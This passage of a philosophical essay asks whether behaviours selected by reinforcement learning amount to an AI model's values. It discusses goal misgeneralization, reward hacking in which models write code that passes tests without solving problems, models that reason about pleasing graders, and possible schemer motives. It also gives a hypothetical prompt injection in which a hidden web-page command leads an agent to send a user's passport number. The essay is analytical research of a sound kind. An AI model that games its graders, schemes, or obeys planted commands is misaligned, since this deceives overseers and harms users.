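Fred Dretske found a similar difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have failed if they are for finding oxygen-free mud, but not if they are for following the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature can represent the more distant feature only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then what it detects could not be a fixed list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer replied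 that learning stops at death, so any creature's list is finite. For a language model, the list is complete once the developers fix its weights.

### Four candidates for one reward

Suppose a model learns by reinforcement to solve math problems, and a second program, the grader, sets the reward by judging whether each answer is right. The model might have been learning to give correct answers, to give answers the grader marks as right, to get a high reward, or to satisfy whoever asks the question. These outcomes usually occur together, but one can occur without the others.

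| What happens | Correct answer | Grader's approval | High reward | Satisfied user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts a persuasive mistake | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A fault records an approved answer as zero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user was hoping for a different answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Correctness, approval and reward form a causal chain like the one in the antelope example. The answer's correctness caused the approval, and the approval caused the high reward, so there was selection for all three. But if no users took part in the training, user satisfaction caused nothing, and there was at most selection *of* answers that would have satisfied people.

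We can say that a frog's snapping is for food because only food ever helped it, and swallowing a pellet gained it nothing. But suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and the grader approves 57 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Training strengthens all 61 approved answers equally, including the 4 wrong ones. The argument that made food the purpose of the snap therefore makes approval, or the high number, the purpose of the model's answers.

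Someone who holds that a disposition was selected for correctness can appeal to Millikan's notion of a derived function. If the developers set up the training to produce correct answers, the model's tendencies may have that purpose too. A model that won approval by writing persuasive mistakes would then earn high rewards while failing to do what its developers intended. If the rewards come from a network that imitates human raters, errors in the imitation also affect which answers training strengthens, even if the raters cared only about truth.

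### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a case like the frog's pellet in networks that learned to play simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

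An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got 59.13 per cent of the randomly placed coins, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got 55.50 per cent. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was visible behind the agent.

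The arithmetic explains why training did not prevent this. Suppose that one agent has the disposition "get the coin", that another has the disposition "go right", and that neither ever dies. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both earn 10 points per level, and no reward can favour one over the other. Now suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 per cent of the levels, and that "go right" misses half of those coins, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did. Then "go right" earns on average

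0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 9.9

while "get the coin" still earns 10. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two dispositions' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If "get the coin" starts with a share of 1 per cent, we can calculate how long it takes to draw level.

| Levels with a randomly placed coin | "Get the coin" earns | "Go right" earns | Units of time until the shares are equal |
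|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | Never |
| 2% | 10 | 9.9 | 46 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 | 4.6 |

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different proportions of levels that placed the coin at random. With just 2 per cent of such levels, the agents were much better at pursuing the coin, and higher proportions helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

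But a difference in reward doesn't guarantee that training will separate two dispositions. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first put cheese in the top right-hand corner, then let its position vary within a larger and larger region around the corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this no longer always led to the cheese. In another maze, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Their rewards had never favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning method.

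When the coin was always at the end of the level, the rewards could not determine whether the CoinRun agent would learn to approach coins or to run to the right. But there is still a fact about which effect its disposition was reinforced for. The reward came from the coin and not from the wall, so whichever disposition the agent acquired, training strengthened it because it led to the coin. So on Millikan's approach, the agent's running is for getting coins, and an agent that runs past a coin has failed by its own standard, like the frog that swallows a pellet.

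Langosco and colleagues would say that the agent has a different goal, which it achieves. Their definition of a goal depends only on how the agent behaves, not on its training history. For each reward function the agent might be pursuing, they multiply the function's prior probability by the probability that an agent pursuing it would act as observed. They add up the results and check whether the total is higher than the same total for mechanisms without goals. In a small grid world, a policy that always went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

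Present behaviour does not always give a clear answer either. The CoinRun agents each had an actor and a critic, like the programs that Tan discusses. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times, away from the position that the critic rated highest. The actor was for moving right and the critic was for being at the wall if we go by behaviour, but both were for the coin if we go by the history of reward, even though neither responded to it much.

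### Shaped by reward without aiming at it

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Reward can change an agent without the agent ever thinking about it. For example, someone might train a robot to put away trash by pressing a button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever led to the trash being put away, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could press the button itself. But thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so they have not been strengthened, and Turner sees no reason why the robot would act on them.

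The obvious objection is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that this selects just as strongly for whatever correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching red objects. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* reaching red objects, not selection *for* it, because the colour had no effect on the reward. But Turner is right about which agents could result, since one that seeks red objects would do just as well in training as one that seeks the goal or the reward.

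His other answer is that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet it did not produce creatures that try to pass on as many genes as possible. People who use contraception, for example, seek sex while deliberately preventing the effect that made the desire for sex spread. Langosco and colleagues observed something similar in a game where agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. Sometimes they even tried to pick up the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys they had.

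Under Turner's argument, some agents may still aim at reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought may also be strengthened, and the person may come to care more about reward. Turner expected such values to be weaker than an agent's other values, because the agent would learn about things like trash long before it learned about reward. But a language model has read a great deal about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

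Richard Ngo distinguishes between an agent's "design objectives", which it was selected or designed to do well at, and its own goals. Insects' instincts maintain complicated societies without any ant needing to want one. Ngo thinks that having goals of one's own depends on abilities that come in degrees, such as considering long plans and choosing between them by their results, and that goals are made out of the agent's concepts. On this view, reproduction was our design objective, and contraception shows that it is not our goal. The post *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* draws a similar distinction between the standard used to judge behaviour during learning and the states that an agent tries to bring about. It notes that people learn and act at the same time, whereas a model whose training has ended only acts.

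A defender of the etiological criterion can reply that it applies to individual dispositions, not to whole organisms. Papineau, borrowing an argument from Neander, holds that sex satisfies the desire for sex, even though the desire spread because sex led to children. So a couple who use contraception still get what the desire is for. Similarly, a network's rewards come at the end of a chain of effects, and each of its dispositions may be for some earlier effect in that chain.

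This is a good answer to the argument from contraception, but it gives an awkward result for CoinRun. If the agent runs to the end of the level when the coin is somewhere else, one could say that the running worked and the level was unusual, just as the desire worked and the pill prevented conception. The running would then be for reaching the end of the level, but Millikan's approach to the frog implies that it is for getting the coin. Defenders of the criterion therefore can't use Neander's argument for contraception and Millikan's for the frog without explaining why the nearer effect counts in one case and the more distant effect in the other. They can't settle this by appealing to people's experience of wanting sex and not babies, because the criterion was supposed to use people's history to explain what they want.

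### One exploit, two descriptions

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned by reinforcement to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers found that when the training prompt presented the exploit as acceptable, the models still learned to use it, but learning it led to less misbehaviour in other situations.

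This case is harder for the etiological criterion than CoinRun. The CoinRun agent had one history, and people disagree about how to describe it. Here, rewards strengthened the same exploit in both runs, but the models came to behave differently in unrelated situations. If the rewarded outcome fixes what a model values, these two models should have the same values.

We can check whether the selected outcome was the same by imagining a coding model with two competing dispositions. "Do as asked" governs 90 per cent of its answers and "do whatever passes" the other 10 per cent. If the prompt asks for a real solution, "do as asked" passes the tests 30 per cent of the time, while "do whatever passes" uses the exploit and always passes. If the prompt permits the exploit, both use it and always pass. We assume that each round of training changes a disposition's share in proportion to how often it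 earns the reward.

| Share of "do whatever passes" | Prompt asks for a real solution | Prompt permits the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 27% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 55% | 10% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 10% |

Both models now use the exploit in most of their training tasks. But if someone asks them to tidy up files without deleting anything, the model trained to ignore such instructions is much more likely to delete something.

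In this example, the rewarded outcome is the same in both runs, because the grader rewarded only passed tests. The exploit was obedient in one run and disobedient in the other, but this does not make the rewarded outcomes different, since the grader gave no reward for obedience and an honest solution that passed would have received just as much. The runs differ in which dispositions the rewards strengthened. The rewards favoured disregard for instructions when the prompt asked for a real solution, but favoured neither disregard nor obedience when the prompt permitted the exploit, because both then received the same reward.

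Someone who thinks that values depend on training history can still explain the result, but not by saying that a model values whatever its rewards were given for. A complete list of outputs and rewards would not distinguish the two runs. The history would also have to include the prompts and the model's other dispositions at the time. The persona account of Marks and colleagues offers a similar explanation. A character who cheats when told not to probably has other bad habits, but one who takes a permitted shortcut may not. Anthropic's result does not depend on my division of the model into two dispositions, and a real model may not work this way.

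Similar effects occur without reinforcement. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and changed the prompts to request the undesired behaviour, for example by asking for code that works on the given test cases and fails on all other inputs. In four settings, the models picked up less of the undesired behaviour and still learned most of the skills that the examples were meant to teach. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training also did more to keep models from learning it. We should expect this from next-token training, which raises the score of the next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A prompt that requests the behaviour raises p, so training changes the model less. If the prompt makes a word 90 per cent probable, the change is proportional to 0.1,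 compared with 0.9 if the prompt makes it 10 per cent probable.

Small changes in the wording of a training prompt can affect how widely a behaviour generalises. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented this wider misbehaviour, while prompts that only mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. The tendency remained, since the test prompt "You write secure code" could still bring it out. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) likewise finds that pairing the same examples with different contexts can substantially change which behaviours carry over to new situations, and that anyone can still get the undesired behaviour by asking for it.

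These results make it less likely that selection explains the difference between Anthropic's two runs. Fine-tuning on fixed examples does not select outputs for their effects, so by the etiological criterion it should not create values. But it produces a similar contrast between a model that misbehaves only on request and one that misbehaves generally. A defender of the criterion could say that fine-tuning changes when old dispositions appear without making them values, but would then have to explain why a similar contrast should count as a difference in values when reinforcement produces it.

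### Models that reason about their graders

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research now have some evidence about the case that Turner left open (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader wants, without any special prompting. It calls a model that targets the grader's judgments a "reward-seeker" and compares it to the CoinRun agent, since both do the right thing during training for the wrong reason.

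A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its aims. The model may act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, or mention the grader and then do something else. Højmark and colleagues therefore give models contrasting beliefs about what the grader prefers and see whether their behaviour changes. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when developers reward misbehaviour, also distinguishes mentioning a grader from being motivated by one. In some of its test requests, the users claim to be graders. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and records separately whether it mentions the claim, whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer, and whether it suspects a test.

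Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming, can make a model's behaviour hard to interpret. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may realise that this is a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction. If it follows the dangerous instructions for that reason, a tendency to do what was actually rewarded can't explain its action. The model wants the grader's approval but is mistaken about how to get it.

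It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. A comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites checks of OpenAI's traffic, in which reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 1 in 10,000 conversations with its coding tool and about 3 in 10,000 ChatGPT replies. The commenter thinks these figures are probably too low for earlier models, and considers it unclear how much later training removed the tendency rather than just hiding it.

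Some people doubt that the models are pursuing any such goal. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* argues that Anthropic's Opus model does not act as it would if it wanted to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, and compares its behaviour to "obeying an overpowering urge". A researcher who worked on the study of contrasting beliefs replied that the study was an attempt to show more rigorously that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The etiological criterion does not settle this dispute, because an urge can have a selected effect just as a plan can, so the same history of reward could produce either.

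*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that several motives people have predicted for powerful AI systems would all do well in reinforcement learning: seeking reward, following a collection of learned habits, and pursuing some long-term goal of their own. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three examples. A "fitness-seeker" wants reward, or the influence that comes from being the model that developers deploy. A "schemer" wants that influence only as a means to some later end. A "kludge" pursues various things that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user. If flattery earns reward during training, all three will flatter, and the rewards will strengthen all three equally. They would behave differently only when flattery stopped earning reward. The kludge might then keep flattering people, while the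 fitness-seeker would look for whatever did earn reward.

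## Is being selected either sufficient or necessary for being a value?

A model that keeps flattering people after flattery stops earning reward still has a disposition that training selected because of its effects. If selection is sufficient for being a value, the model must value something in flattering people, but it is much less obvious that it does. A good way to test whether selection is sufficient is to find a tendency that training clearly selected but that hardly anyone would call a value.

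### Long answers

Human-feedback training often makes a model's answers longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They took language models with 7 billion weights that had already been fine-tuned with supervision, and trained them further on general questions, technical questions and dialogues. For this they used PPO and a reward network trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

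Longer answers may get higher rewards because they contain more. To separate length from other qualities, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. An improvement within a bin must come from something other than length. They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens. A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, then compared these models' answers with the starting model's.

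| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before reinforcement | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after reinforcement | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

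The technical answers were already near the maximum length, which probably explains why length mattered less there. On the general questions, the reward network had learned little besides length. When the researchers balanced its training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

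The judges' preferences depended on more than length. On the general questions, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens, and the judges preferred these answers only 48 per cent of the time. The length-only reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, which the judges preferred more often. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving too far from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by describing things more fully. In Sober's terms, there was selection for length but only selection of fuller description.

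These models were small and the numbers may not carry over to current ones, but one clear case is enough to test whether selection is sufficient. Training selected for length, yet few people would say the models value long answers. If each token counts as an output, Butlin's instrumental view does not obviously rule out length as a value, because reinforcement credits an opening such as "There are several reasons" for the length that follows.

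The models may value a high score and treat length as a means to it. If so, we should expect them to stop favoring length when it no longer raises their score. Animal psychologists have a test for this.

### Pressing the lever for pellets nobody wants

In an outcome-devaluation experiment, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then feed it the pellets away from the lever and make it ill afterwards, until it refuses them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces food it dislikes. If it presses much less than rats that still like the pellets, its pressing is goal-directed. If it presses just as much, the pressing is a habit, triggered by the sight of the lever whether or not the rat still wants the pellets.

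Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues found in the early 1980s that moderately trained rats pressed a lever for food less after the food was devalued, whereas rats with much more training often kept pressing. This is a problem for the claim that being selected is sufficient for being a value, because reward had strengthened the pressing in both groups, and for longer in the rats whose pressing no longer depended on wanting the food.

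A defender could reasonably say that the habit still has the function of getting pellets and that the rat stopped valuing them, but they would be conceding that a habit can have the function of getting something the animal doesn't value. Appealing to recent selection, as Godfrey-Smith does for functions, doesn't help, because the illness changed how the rat valued the pellets without changing the pressing.

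Other selected states may also fail to be desires. Dretske treated hunger as a desire for food, but Butlin argues in a 2017 paper that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, partly because of experiments on how animals learn what food is worth. Rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets when they were fairly full do not press harder as soon as they become hungry. They first have to eat the pellets while hungry. Natural selection gave hunger its function, but hunger alone does not make the rats want those pellets.

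### Devaluing a network's reward

We can apply the same test to an artificial learner in the door game from earlier. After long training with Q-learning, opening the door has a value of about 9 and picking up the coin about 10, while the sweet at the start has a value of 3. Suppose coins become worthless, and we repeatedly put the system straight into the room until the value of picking up a coin falls to zero. Q-learning updates an action's value only when the system takes that action, so opening the door still has a value of about 9.

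When the system returns to the start, it opens the door. If it can still learn, the door's value falls to 4.5 and then to 2.25, so it goes through the door twice without earning any points before it takes the sweet. If its developers have fixed its weights, it keeps opening the door forever. A system such as R-Max calculates the results of its actions each time, so it finds that the door now leads to 0.9 × 0 = 0 points and takes the sweet immediately. Butlin counts both systems as agents, but only R-Max passes the devaluation test.

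A language model's weights don't change in response to a bad experience after release, so the experimenter would have to change what the outcome is worth through the prompt, or by fine-tuning on text that contains no examples of the behaviour, such as text describing graders' approval as worthless or harmful. We know that the rat no longer wants the pellets because it refuses to eat them, and the experiment on the model would need a similar check, such as a direct choice between approval and something else. If the model chose the other thing but still wrote in the way that used to win approval, its way of writing would be a habit.

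The OpenAI and Apollo Research study of reward-seeking comes close to this. It changed models' beliefs about what a grader prefers, which is like changing what the lever does rather than what the pellets are worth. Psychologists also change what the lever does in animal experiments, for example by delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses it. Someone who changes her answers when she hears that the examiner likes jokes is responding to what earns approval, but she might still be seeking approval out of habit.

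*Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether models do better work to bring about outcomes they say they prefer. Language models choose fairly consistently between pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved, and some people have concluded that they have value systems like ours. But the paper points out that people show they value something by working harder to get it, which a choice between two options does not let a model do. The experiment therefore let models vary the quality of their work. The quality changed when the prompt urged them to make an effort, gave them a role to play or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when good work would bring about the outcomes they had said they preferred.

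This looks more like a habit, which responds to cues, than the pursuit of an outcome. But a model might reasonably doubt that a better essay will save anyone's life, and then it would have no reason to try harder even if it cared. A rat, by contrast, knows that the lever works because it has pressed it and eaten.

### The man who turns on radios

Passing such tests may not be enough to make something a value either. Many philosophers think of a desire as a disposition to act. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Warren Quinn's 1993 example of Radioman challenges this view. Radioman has an inner state that, together with his beliefs, makes him turn on any radio he finds. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees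 nothing good about radios being on.

Unlike the rat with a habit, Radioman adapts his behaviour to his beliefs. If he thought a radio was unplugged, he would presumably plug it in. On Stalnaker's definition, he desires that radios be on. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn them on, which suggests that it lacks something ordinary desires have.

A history of selection would not make turning on radios one of Radioman's values. Suppose he does it because his parents praised him for it throughout his childhood. He would still see nothing good in it. Someone who holds that selection is sufficient could reply that he values praise, but we can suppose he stopped caring about his parents' praise years ago.

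Butlin later used Radioman to argue that having goals is not enough for having desires. His paper *The agency in language agents* responds to Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini, who hold that some language agents have beliefs and desires. A language agent is a program that repeatedly queries a language model and carries out its answers, usually with a stored memory and a list of goals. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the paper as it stood in 2024.

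According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin now answers the question he left open in 2022 about models such as InstructGPT. He counts chatbots with reinforcement training as agents, because the training credits individual tokens for what they lead to. He treats chatbots without further training as borderline, since they might learn systematically from what is in their prompt. But he holds that an agent with goals has desires only if it meets two further conditions:

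- *Use in practical reasoning*: the process that chooses actions must be one that succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve the agent's objectives.
- *Coherent acquisition*: the agent must acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, these include a shared system of reward, frustration when desires conflict, activities that strengthen some desires and let others fade, and reflection that endorses or represses them.

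The main example used by Butlin's opponents was a system from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 simulated characters live in a small town. Each has a biography, goals and a record of its experiences in ordinary language, and a language model decides what it does next. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and organised it. Butlin accepts that these characters are agents, but he denies that their goals meet the coherence condition, because their designers fixed the goals. The characters reflect on their memories but never revise their goals.

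History still matters to both conditions, though differently than in the original proposal. A language model trained only to predict text might write a plan because a plan usually comes next in similar text. The plan would be a good prediction even if it could not work. The model meets the practical-reasoning condition only if training has also given it the function of responding to a stated goal with outputs that serve that goal. Training could do this without selecting for any particular goal.

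The coherence condition concerns how an agent acquired its desires, but it does not require selection for an outcome. A model's tendency to give long answers partly meets the condition, since one reward network scored those answers along with everything else the model did. But that training did not make the model weigh long answers against, say, the reader's time, unless the reward network's scores happened to reflect that tradeoff.

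History probably does not make the difference in the coherence condition, though. If Radioman came to like the thought that his neighbours would hear a friendly voice, turning on radios would start to make sense that same day. He lacked a connection between turning on radios and his other concerns, and he can gain one without a new history. Butlin could say that only certain processes reliably produce such connections. This seems right, but then the process would be evidence that a state is a desire, not part of what a desire is. His condition also excludes a mind whose desires fit together by luck, and duplicates without a history make this hard case unavoidable.

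### Goals that arrive without selection

Selection isn't sufficient for being a value, and it doesn't seem to be necessary either. People form new desires all the time, and nothing can have selected the desire of the first person who wanted to dance around a magnolia tree with two carrots for horns.

An even simpler example is a language agent asked to find the cheapest train from Paris to Milan that arrives before noon. The agent compares timetables, notices that a connection is too short and tries another route. The request changed none of its weights, so training can't have selected this goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve "a given goal", regardless of how long the model has had that goal.

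A defender of necessity could say that the goal belongs to the person who asked rather than to the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test for when a system's apparent mental states are really someone else's. A puppet has no mental states of its own because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about its movements explain each movement. The person who asked about trains didn't know which timetables the agent would check, so her beliefs and desires don't explain each of its actions in this way.

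Another view is that something is a goal because the agent reasons, when acting, about how to reach it. This would cover both the magnolia dance and the train without requiring any history. Butlin considered such views in 2022 and objected that they cannot distinguish AlexNet from the Atari-playing DQN, since neither reasons much before it produces an output. This objection is weaker than it seems, because DQN uses Q-learning and would fail the devaluation test, so someone who holds the view could accept that DQN acts out of habit.

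### Derived functions

Millikan keeps selection necessary without requiring that it act on each new goal. Her example is a chameleon whose skin changes to match whatever it sits on. (Real chameleons change colour mostly to signal to each other, so a cuttlefish is a more accurate example.) Selection favoured a mechanism for producing skin that matched the animal's surroundings. Millikan calls this mechanism's function relational, because it specifies a relation between skin and surroundings but no particular colour. If the animal sits on a pattern that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism's function is to produce that pattern. The new skin then has the derived function of matching the pattern, and it fails if it doesn't match, even though no ancestor ever looked like that.

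This fits the train example. Suppose developers rewarded the model for carrying out many different instructions. Training then selected a general capacity whose relational function is to carry out whatever instruction the model is given. The particular request determines the specific function, as the particular surface does for the chameleon. The agent's state therefore has the derived function of finding a cheap train, and an agent that returns an expensive one has failed by a standard that comes from its own training.

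The same request can therefore create a goal in one model and not in another. A base model might search for trains equally well, but training selected it for continuing text, so the derived function of its state is to write what such a document would contain. If most documents of that kind ended with an expensive train, ending with an expensive train would fulfil that function.

The capacity must also keep its function after release, when the weights no longer vary and selection has nothing to act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Schwartz's suggestion that a trait keeps its function during such a period if it is still useful. If so, following instructions would keep its function as long as people found it helpful.

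Derived functions help less with the magnolia dance. Selection presumably favoured a capacity to form desires because people's desires often led them to things that were good for them. But while the chameleon has an existing surface to match, nobody has yet danced the dance, so the dance cannot determine what the desire is for. One could say that each desire's function is to bring about its own object, but this assumes that the desire already has an object. Papineau's suggestion that new desires get their objects from older concepts fills the gap. The derived function then explains why the desire can succeed or fail, and the concepts explain what would count as success.

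Having a derived function may also not be enough to make something a value. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease occasionally give people who never gambled a powerful urge to gamble. On Millikan's theory, what a mechanism produces can have a derived function even when bad conditions interfered with the mechanism, so the urge may have the function of getting the person to gamble. Many of these people would call the urge a compulsion and say they don't value gambling at all. According to the talk abstract *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many philosophers who think satisfied desires make a life go better count only "genuine" desires, in order to exclude compulsions. If genuine desires had to involve conscious experience, a system without experience could not have any, whatever its training had selected.

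An agent instructed to "turn on every radio you find" would be an artificial Radioman. The state this instruction produces would have a derived function, because it came from a selected capacity to follow instructions, but we would have no more reason to call it a value than in Radioman's case. At most, the agent might value doing what people ask. Whether it does depends on what happens when doing so conflicts with its other tendencies, and on whether it would still obey if obeying no longer served a purpose.

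Suppose the agent is reading a web page about trains, and the page contains a hidden command to send the user's passport number to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it may do so as skilfully as it searched for trains, and a theory of goals based on present behaviour would treat the two actions alike. If training selected the capacity for carrying out the user's instructions, sending the number is a malfunction, like a chameleon matching the wrong surface. But if the developers rewarded the agent for obeying any command in its input, and every command in training came from the user, then "carry out the user's instructions" and "obey any command in the input" fit the rewards equally well. The selection theory then has the same problem as it does with the frog and the pellet.

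## Would a duplicate with a different history have the same values?

Suppose some computer parts fell together by chance into an exact duplicate of the machine that runs the train-booking agent, including its weights. The duplicate would find the same trains, and if it read the same hidden command, it would send off the passport number. But training did not select its capacity to follow instructions, so according to the selection theory, it has no function to fulfil by finding a train or to fail at by obeying the stranger. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject the theory, because the two agents will behave alike in the same conditions.

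### Swampman

The best-known version of this objection uses a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

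Davidson thought that Swampman would mean nothing by its words and would have no thoughts. It couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because it had never met them, and it hadn't learned the word "house" from houses. His theory of meaning required causal contact with things, and selection played no part in it. But he allowed that an accidental creature could think, and wrote that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history.

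Other philosophers used the Swampman story to argue against theories like Papineau's. Like a thirsty person, Swampman goes to the tap when its throat is dry and stops looking for water after a drink. But no earlier drink explains why Swampman has the state that sends it to the tap, so on a selected-effects theory nothing counts as satisfying that state.

Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an example about a car. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Toyota Tercel, exact in every way except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel level. Dretske says the gauge isn't failing to do its job, even if we might want to call it broken, because nothing designed it to show the fuel level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could accept this about the gauge and still resist it about Swampman, because of consciousness.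 If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has an experience of red when it looks at a tomato. It then presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, which is already a state about something. Dretske's answer is that experience depends on history too, so Swampman has none. This is consistent, but it is at least as surprising as the claim it defends.

### Why some philosophers accept the result

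Millikan and Neander agree that Swampman has no beliefs or desires, and deny that this counts against their theories. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 1996) relies on real kinds, which are groups we can generalise about reliably and for a reason. Human livers resemble one another because people have common ancestors, so a doctor who has studied some can predict how others will behave. The doctor's predictions would also hold for Swampman's liver, but only by luck. *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman* (Millikan, 2010) adds a reason to distrust our intuitions about the case. It argues that no shared set of criteria fixes the meaning of a basic empirical term, so we cannot find out what the term covers by asking when we would apply it. People in 1700 would have applied "water" to any clear, tasteless liquid that filled the rivers, and they would have been wrong if it wasn't H2O.

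Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails. Being H2O explains why water boils and flows as it does, but a history of selection does not explain what a mental state does now, since Swampman's states do the same things without that history. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together, and need not explain how each member works. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, agile flight and large mouths or beaks because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in the air. Animals that represent their surroundings also share many features, such as recognising the same object from different angles and adjusting their responses by learning. Systems for representing the surroundings evolved separately many times, so Papineau concludes that selection unites them.

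Papineau's defence of the theory depends on Swampman being imaginary. He grants that if the world contained many swamp creatures, selection would not be what all things that represent have in common, and science could not have identified it as their essence.

In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) also gives imaginary cases little weight. He puts Swampmen in the same category as "cow-sharks", exact duplicates of sharks that happen to have cows for mothers. Some philosophers think such things matter because they are logically possible, but Dennett sees no reason why a theory of the mind should hold in every logically possible world. His position doesn't help the selection theory much, because he also doubts that belief has the sort of essence that Papineau is looking for.

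These replies are harder to use for neural networks because Swampman is only a thought experiment, while an engineer can give two networks the same weights through different processes in an afternoon.

### Identical numbers from different sources

In the door game from earlier, long training leaves the system with just three numbers: 9 for opening the door, 10 for the coin and 3 for the sweet. Other systems could contain the same numbers without having learned them.

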